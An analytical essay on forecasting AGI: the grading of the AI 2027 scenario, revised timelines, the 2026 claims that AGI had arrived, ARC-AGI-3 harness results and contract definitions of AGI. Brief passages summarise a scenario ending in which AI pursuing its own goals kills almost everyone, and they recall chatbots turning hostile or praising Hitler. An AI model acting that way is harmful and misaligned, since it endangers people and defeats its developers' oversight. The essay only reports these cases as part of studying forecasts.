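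## AI 2027, a scenario graded by its authors

Forecasters can also get early feedback by writing a scenario with dates and comparing it with what happens. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published one, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has since graded the scenario's early steps and used the results to adjust its forecasts.

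The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Unreliable AI agents go on sale in mid-2025, and by early 2026 AI makes software research 1.5 times as fast as humans could alone. In early 2027 AI comes close to doing all of the company's coding, and China steals its best model. AI then improves itself so quickly that by the end of the year it is far better than the best humans at every kind of mental work. In one ending the race continues and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

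### What the authors predicted

In *The AI 2027 Report* (2025), the five authors call the story their "best guess", a description that fits the outline better than the details. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that they chose what they thought most likely on the main points, then filled in details they knew were improbable. They gave the AI's particular goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%.

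Choosing the most likely option at every step would have made the story less realistic. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A story without strange events would be right about any single month 97% of the time, but the chance of two years without one is only 48%.

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began writing in early 2024. By publication it was 2028, but moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work, so the authors kept the original dates. Lifland says they all still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. His own median for a superhuman coder, an early milestone in the story, was 2030. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders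 to take about three times as long as the other forecasters expected, according to a post copied on Longterm Wiki.

### Turning a result into a pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026). They estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. A Brier score wouldn't work because it needs a probability for each event, and the scenario gives only a single date.

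SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs, is a simple example. The authors started from a score of 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Dividing the actual gain by the predicted gain gives

pace = (74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) ≈ 19%

Faults in the benchmark may explain part of this shortfall. OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a system that wrote only correct code might still have scored below 85%.

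Other quantities are easier to grade by comparing when the scenario and reality reached the same value. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the story, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after about six months, which is between a third and a half of the scenario's pace. But valuations jump when a company sells shares, so the result depends heavily on when the scenario is graded. One of the authors later said that valuation was about on track.

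Other results were better. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace predicted by a typical curve from Lifland and Kokotajlo's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace predicted by the curve on their published graph, which contained an error.

They then had to combine 15 predictions, seven of them about computing power. Averaging by category gave between 58% and 66%, and they reported about 65%. Without categories, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. They reasonably chose to average by category, which lowered their grade, because they were less uncertain about computing power than about what AI could do with it.

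#### The speedup of AI research

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up software research. After the blog Second Thoughts drew attention to this figure, one of the authors replied that it mostly reflected a change of mind about the starting level. AI Futures Project explains that the authors had set the speedup for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. Their later estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for early 2025.

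The reply explains the number, but the grading still gave this speedup the same weight as the other categories. The speedup drives everything that happens in the story from 2027 on, so it matters more to the date of AGI than OpenAI's share price does. It is also the hardest category to measure.

#### Judging the rest of the story

Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the predictions without numbers by quoting the story and commenting on each passage, and they found most of these predictions on pace. Some were easy. They admit that their description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. They were wrong to give OpenBrain a lead of 3 to 9 months, since the top American companies seemed to be within two months of each other. They had also predicted no more incidents as extreme as Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning hostile in 2023. They call the "MechaHitler"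 episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, only a potential counterexample, because users had prompted some of it.

Another judge could reach different verdicts. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated a passage in which the AIs of 2025 work more like employees as "fairly accurate". AI Forecast Ledger graded Sam Altman's similar prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. A reader of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model has the right goals until something goes wrong.

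### From 65% to 75%

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast.

The rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up, because the group also changed what it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the very low SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also split the speedup of AI research into two estimates, one for public models and one for models inside the companies. Removing expired predictions makes sense for measuring current speed, but finding out how much of the rise was real would require grading both dates with the same list. Averaging the February predictions one by one would also have turned 65% into 75%.

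The group's largest error in August was about public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in its chosen survey. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year earlier. A reader objected that the authors mostly notice people who get excited about AI. One of the authors agreed that, knowing nothing else, people should trust the chosen measure over the group's impression. Someone in the discussion also said that public attention shouldn't count toward a forecast of AI's abilities, and leaving it out would have raised the pace.

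In its qualitative review, the group called the early-2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, because China didn't seem to have merged its AI projects into a national effort.

### Turning a pace into a date

If reality keeps moving at a constant fraction of the story's pace, then

new date = start + (date in the story − start) / pace

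In the story, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, at 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these events would happen about 32 and 51 months after publication. The table applies the formula to other results from the two gradings.

| Pace | Source of the figure | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
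| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline result, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's figure, August | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The middle rows agree with the published conversions, which are less precise ("late-2027 to mid-2029" and "mid-2027"). If the conversion used only the 17% figure for the speedup of AI research, AI would not automate coding until 2035.

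The formula requires the pace to stay constant, which Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't expect. In February they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the start of the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2028. That is a larger change than the one from 65% to 75%. The formula also requires the story's order and spacing of events to be right, including the single year between automated coding and superintelligence. If that step takes five years, dividing by 0.75 won't reveal it.

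Kokotajlo himself gives the grading little weight. In August he moved his forecast for automated coding one month earlier because of it.

### Outside checks

Outsiders haven't consistently graded the scenario more harshly than its authors, who might be lenient about their own forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that almost everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. That is five months of the scenario in six, or about 83% of the predicted pace, compared with the authors' own estimate of 65%. *Agents lag behind AI 2027’s schedule* was less favorable. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the forecasters routinely compare influential models with outcomes. The biggest improvement an independent grader could make would be to fix the list of metrics in advance.

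Independent forecasters also overestimated progress on SWE-bench. In a survey about AI in 2025, respondents expected the best score to be 88% at the end of the year, and it was 81%. So the AI 2027 authors' error on this benchmark doesn't show that they were unusually optimistic. Survey respondents also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas the AI 2027 authors did well on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that having overshot is little reason for forecasters as a whole to change their views.

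Epoch AI also found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. Low scores are therefore some evidence against early dates. But the link is weak, since some people expect both high scores and a late date.

### Early steps and later ones

The fifteen graded predictions are far from independent, like the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, because most depend on the same few trends in coding and computing power. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 could also have predicted unreliable agents and rising revenue. AI 2027 differs from slower forecasts mainly in what it predicts for 2027, when AI starts to improve itself in the scenario.

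The time horizon shows how a good early grade can mislead. The scenario's curve, which gave a pace of 104%, bends upward and reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR tested Mythos Preview in March and estimated its horizon at 3.1 hours. To reach 120 hours by December, the horizon would have to double more than five times in about nine months, or once every seven or eight weeks. Even on METR's fastest trend, it doubles only every 89 days. Naam adds that data on work inside OpenAI and Google fall far below the scenario's curve.

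An earlier forecast failed in this way. A reader of the February grading quoted Alexander's review of a model by Ajeya Cotra, who had used the cost of computing to estimate when AI would become transformative. She was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. That error was enough to make her date wrong. Anyone who had checked only her predictions about spending and hardware would have given her a good grade.

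The authors accept part of this. In February they wrote that even at the end of 2026 it would probably be hard to tell whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Their method also includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but they haven't specified what result would show that.

### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast several milestones, which makes their changes of mind hard to follow. An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. A *superhuman coder* is similar but somewhat stronger. A *superhuman AI researcher* can take over AI research as a whole. The group uses "AGI" to mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

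| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | Superhuman coder in 2030 |
| August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029, AGI in December 2030 | Full coding automation in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

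The forecast dates moved later in the first year partly because progress was slower than in the scenario. Press reports based on a new model's output made the shift look larger. For example, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave May 2031 for automated coding, about a year and a half later than Kokotajlo's own median.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the move to mid-2028. Some of the group's changes would have moved the dates even if AI had not progressed. For example, the group cut the time horizon it requires of an automated coder from three years to one, which alone brings the date forward by 5 to 10 months at METR's doubling times.

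In August the group admitted that it didn't know which time horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder, so it added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The group's preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. In a simple version of the model, the wait is

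5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21 months

which ends around May 2028. But estimates of present uplift vary widely. Starting from 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, the wait ends in May 2029. Starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, it ends in September 2027. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him about the same answer. The agreement is only modest support, since he chose the inputs to all of them, and the group acknowledges that it may have favored its existing views without meaning to.

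#### The November revision

The largest change followed METR's investigation of how AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. According to thezvi, Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at about 4%. Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. All the update's authors now expected such a researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They calculated that if METR was right, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

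In February this part of the story had received the lowest grade. That earlier measurement was the authors' estimate for the industry, while the later one covers a single company. Even allowing for that difference, a pace figure is hard to trust when its most important component can go from far behind to ahead in nine months. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. In the story, the speedup from AI is already 1.5 times by early 2026 and reaches 1.9 by the end of that year, so METR's range includes values well behind schedule and well ahead of it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* points out that the investigation also relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that outsiders can't see.

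Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but denies that METR's findings are evidence of what will happen after that. People who expect AGI later often think that progress will then depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster AI research might not provide. This is the strongest criticism of the November forecast, because the new evidence is about the step the two sides disagree on least. Lifland had allowed in August that a data shortage could delay even automated coding, but guessed the delay would be small.

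The forecasts also became harder to score in August. Until then the authors had not agreed on whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They now forecast only what would happen without a deliberate slowdown, which they consider more informative. But they are also urging companies and governments to slow down. If there is a slowdown in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher appears, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was wrong.

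## The claims of 2026 that AGI has already arrived

In 2026, four professors, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, the president of OpenAI and about a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll claimed that AGI had already arrived. Many forecasters still expected it to be years away, although the two sides were judging much the same systems.

### The argument in *Nature*

In *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego made the most careful case for arrival, arguing that large language models already have general intelligence by any reasonable standard. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they began by rejecting four common requirements: that an AGI be perfect, master every subject, think as humans do, and surpass humans. No person is perfect or masters every subject, yet we call people generally intelligent.

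Chen and his colleagues then set out three tiers of evidence in place of a single test:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few humans ever make.

They concluded that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third. They answered the objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. To the objection that models have no bodies, they replied that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. They also argued that reliability and profitability are commercial demands, not part of what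 intelligence means.

This argument compares AI with one person at a time. No individual could meet AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task. Chen's conclusion could therefore be right without affecting the survey's 2042 date, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who had forecast AGI in a looser sense. Since no AI reached olympiad gold before July 2025, the three tiers imply that AGI arrived around then at the earliest. A judge who accepted Chen's conclusion would rule that AGI had arrived by the end of 2026. In the example of the three forecasters, that ruling favors the forecast with a 2027 median over the one with a 2060 median by 6 to 1.

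These claims are weakest where they infer general ability from success at hard tasks. If a teenager wins an olympiad medal, we can assume that she can also follow the plot of a film or learn a new card game. We can't assume this about a language model, because its abilities don't come in the combinations we are used to in people. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's newest model can't.

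### The reply from Marcus and his colleagues

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute both the definition of AGI and the evidence behind claims that it has arrived. They argue that AGI has always meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, so high scores on well-known tests can't establish that a system has it. Developers can train a system on material that resembles a test, and the system may then do badly on real problems that differ only slightly from those on the test.

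They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behavior. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The birds succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but this didn't show that they could reason abstractly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

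The news experiment is good evidence of a real weakness in how models behave. But the argument from hidden processes would still apply if a later model learned to withhold judgment when people do, and it is hard to think of any observation that could refute it. The economic evidence is also weaker than it looks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but that is itself a forecast, and companies may be slow to use a system that is already generally intelligent.

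Their claim about unfamiliar tasks is the most useful part of the reply, because people can test it. They wrote before the Navier–Stokes announcement, when they could still say that AI succeeded in mathematics by rapidly recombining known techniques.

Marcus has used more than one standard for AGI. In the summer of 2026, Elon Musk and Sam Altman suggested that AI might already have passed the "singularity", the point beyond which nobody can predict its progress. Marcus replied that it hadn't. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* reports that he pointed to the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage as a test of AGI. The tasks include making Nobel-caliber discoveries, which Chen and his colleagues place in their superhuman tier. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus of moving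 the goalposts, since he had earlier helped write a definition based on a well-educated adult. The accusation seems fair, because another of the tasks is writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. But even if the ten tasks are an unfair test, that isn't evidence that AI would pass a fair one.

### Huang and Brockman

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first claimed that AGI had arrived in March 2026. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman proposes defining AGI as an AI that can do Huang's job, meaning that it can start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He calls this definition perhaps ridiculous and asks whether such an AI is 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang replies. "I think we've achieved AGI."

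Huang then explains that Fridman "said a billion" but didn't say "forever". He thinks an AI agent might create a simple app that a few billion people pay 50 cents to use, and that the business might close soon afterwards, but he doesn't name an agent that has done this. He also puts the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. So by his own answer, AGI hasn't arrived under the first half of Fridman's definition, which is doing Huang's job.

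A single viral app would also be poor evidence of ability. If agents released a million apps, each with a one-in-a-million chance of making a billion dollars, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 63%, even if none of the agents knew anything about business. A company that lasted for years would be better evidence, because the agent running it would have to keep making good decisions.

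Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. He described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there", which R&D World takes as his view of how close AI was to AGI. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would be uneven. It isn't clear what his percentage measured. He could have meant the share of tasks AI can do, the share of the research that is finished, or how convinced he was. None of these gives a date, because the remaining 20% to 30% could take a few months or several decades.

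On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman told journalists he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also predicted that in a couple of years people would date AGI's arrival to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Like the predictions of LEAP's panelists, this one is about a future verdict, but Brockman didn't say whose.

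Three days later Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived, this time without giving a definition. Marcus complained about the missing definition and, according to Fortune (2026), also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February and had supplied the chips for Astra. The investment doesn't make Huang wrong, but people's interests matter more when they give no definition, because we can then only go by how far we trust their judgment.

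OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company describes it as AI that is generally smarter than humans. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects in Information Age that the second definition doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She also thinks the charter lets wages and markets determine what counts as intelligence.

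The charter's definition is at least partly testable, and OpenAI's own figures suggest that AI hasn't met it. Astra scored 50% on OpenAI's internal design tasks and 40.9% on its internal data science tasks, according to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI doesn't give human scores for comparison, so this isn't proof. But OpenAI's agents also failed most of the longer research tasks it measured in October, and systems with these results probably don't outperform people at most valuable work.

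Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't seem to think the question matters. Shortly before the launch he said AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and called it an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Two scores for the same model

Brockman supported his claim partly with Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. This test measures how well an AI handles something new, so it is directly relevant to the dispute between Chen and Marcus. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

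ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and found that humans can solve all of them. It measures efficiency by counting actions, and the human baseline for each level is the median count among people who finished it.

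In late July the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2%. On September 3 ARC Prize published two sets of scores for Astra, obtained with different *harnesses*, the software through which a model takes a test. A harness passes the game's state to the model, sends back the model's moves, and controls what the model can remember between turns.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra under both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

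| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. This suggests that in the Standard harness, Astra mainly lacked a good way to remember what it had already worked out.

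ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A good argument for the adapter is that the human players didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The adapter's score seems more relevant to whether a company has built a system that can learn these games as well as people can, while the Standard score is better for judging how much of that ability belongs to the model alone.

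OpenAI reported the higher score, announcing that Astra "saturates" the test with 99.9%. It explained in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use better and doesn't specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The results table lists the 99.9% next to 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the test in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still an eightfold improvement in one generation. Many outlets repeated the misleading comparison, including The Next Web, which later admitted doing so.

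#### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. It kept to that position in September, which partly protects it from the charge of moving the goalposts. The test's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Someone who can learn any of them might still be unable to learn how to run a school or settle a dispute between neighbors, so the test covers only a narrow part of "any skill a human can" learn.

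The result should still change some minds. In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. The result also counts against the claim by Marcus and his colleagues that language models break down on new tasks. They could reply that games of one general type are only one kind of novelty, but they would then need to name another kind on which they expect the models to fail.

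Astra makes fewer moves than human players but costs more. Human players cost ARC Prize about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The $18,817 it spent on Astra's best run would have paid for more than 1,400 human attempts, many more than the test has games. LEAP's definition of AGI allows a system to cost at most five times as much as human labor, and Astra would probably fail that condition here.

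ARC Prize also tried Astra in a setup that let it write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of a model and its tools, since the human players had no such help. Whether a model and its tools count as one system was also a question with Metaculus's requirement for a unified system, and people who disagree about it could give opposite rulings on the same run.

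The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and AGI, and ARC Prize is already planning harder tests. This makes sense for research, but forecasters can't tell in advance which test will be the last. A forecast that AI will "reach AGI by ARC Prize's standard in 2028" would be a forecast that ARC Prize will have no tests left that people pass and AI fails.

### Replacing yes or no with a grade

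In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which grades systems instead of setting a single threshold. It rates a system's performance separately from how general it is. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system gets a level only if it performs that well on most cognitive tasks. The researchers rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "emerging AGI", so under their scheme AGI had, in one sense, already arrived before any of the claims of 2026.

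The scheme makes some disputes easier to describe. Chen and Marcus could agree that a model is emerging or competent, and disagree only about which level counts as AGI. But the researchers left open which tasks belong on the list and what proportion of them a system has to do well. The level depends on those choices, so two graders could still give the same model different levels.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and a large group of colleagues, including Marcus, proposed a more exact definition of AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence and scored each out of 10, so a system with 100 points would count as AGI. By their published scores, two OpenAI models had developed these abilities unevenly.

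| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

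The total of 57% depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. Someone who thinks that intelligence consists of knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning would count only the first four rows, and GPT-5 would get 36 points out of 40, or 90%. Someone who thinks that a mind needs all ten abilities could use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. GPT-5 would then get zero, because it scored nothing for storing long-term memories.

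A single weak ability can matter just as much when the overall score is high. A model with full marks in everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% under the published method, which sounds very close to AGI. Yet if it worked at a company, it would have to relearn its colleagues' names every day. It might do well as a consultant on separate problems but be hopeless as a manager. It might still qualify for a high level under a "most tasks" rule like Google DeepMind's.

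Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that developers can hide such a gap by letting a model read more text at once instead of giving it a real memory. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar issue, because the harness, the software around the model, helped it keep track of its earlier work. A grader would have to decide whether to credit a system with abilities that the harness supplies.

Better grading wouldn't end every disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organizations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines even when they use the same definition. Chen and Marcus also disagree about facts, such as how well language models handle new problems. A shared definition would at least make those factual disagreements easier to find and test.

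### Whether arrival would matter

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They define a milestone as an event that observers can recognize and that has immediate consequences, such as the first nuclear explosion. They think no level of AI ability will work like that. Companies take years or decades to reorganize around a new technology, so even a very capable system wouldn't transform the economy as soon as it came out. If we define AGI by what a system can do, we can't tell from its arrival when the effects will come, and if we define it by its effects, we can recognize it only afterwards.

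The events of September 2026 fit this argument well. A company president and a chip supplier announced that AGI had arrived, but the announcements changed very little about what people could do with AI, because Astra would have had the same abilities if neither man had used the term.

The best reply is that some important effects don't depend on the wider economy. An AI company can use a new system in its own research as soon as the system works, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, mostly because of AI, which is some evidence that this has begun. If AI research becomes largely automatic, a fairly small improvement in ability could have large consequences within months. People who worry about this have good reason to forecast the date of AGI even if its boundary is unclear.

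This reply works only for the ability to automate AI research, not for AGI in general. A system could automate AI research and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept most of the reply and say that forecasters should name the ability that concerns them. The AI Futures Project did this when it forecast automated coders and AI researchers.

### When money depended on a declaration

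For several years, agreements between Microsoft and OpenAI gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would end or change once OpenAI achieved AGI, so both companies had a practical reason to care what the term meant.

| Version | How they would settle whether AGI had arrived | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board would decide | Microsoft's license covered only technology from before AGI |
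| 2023, according to later press reports | OpenAI would need systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | Microsoft's access to new technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Microsoft's exclusive rights, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft |
| April 2026 | No ruling needed for the payments | Payments continue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI builds |

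The original arrangement had a conflict of interest because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and its own board would make the ruling. The reported profit test reduced the role of opinion, but it measured commercial success instead of intelligence. An ordinary system with a billion paying customers might pass more easily than a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away.

The 2025 version of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI came closest to what a forecaster would want, because experts independent of the company claiming AGI would check the claim. Microsoft (2025) announced the expert panel without naming its members or publishing a definition of AGI. The agreement also made the panel's decision matter less, because it extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

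In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming it hadn't changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft's license stopped being exclusive, and OpenAI's payments became "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, "as far as I can tell". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, reached the same conclusion. Both were interpreting the announcement, and the contract may still mention AGI for other purposes.

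If the 2025 terms had still applied in September, an official declaration about Astra would have sent the question to a panel with a written definition and a lot of money at stake. Because they no longer applied, Brockman could give a personal opinion at a press briefing without anyone having to decide whether he was right.

#### Markets that pay on an announcement

Prediction markets have taken bets on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI by a certain date, and on whether it will announce that it has. An announcement is much easier to check, since nobody has to judge the system, but the result still depends on how the market's rules are worded. If a market pays only when OpenAI officially announces that it has achieved AGI, a strict judge would rule that it hasn't done so. Brockman spoke as the company's president at its own briefing, but he described a personal belief, and The Next Web reports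 that OpenAI's official account didn't use the term. If the market instead accepts a consensus of news reports, a trader could point to the Axios headline, which attributes the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI.

The price of such a market also combines the chance that AGI exists with the chance that the company will say so. Imagine a trader who thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI will have AGI by the deadline. If it does, the trader expects an announcement with 50% probability, and if it doesn't, with 10%. The chance of an announcement is then

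0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

Now suppose a contract change removes a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI, as apparently happened in April 2026, and the trader lowers those two probabilities to 30% and 5%. The chance of an announcement falls to 12.5%, although the trader's opinion about AGI hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the price might wrongly think that traders had become more pessimistic about AI.
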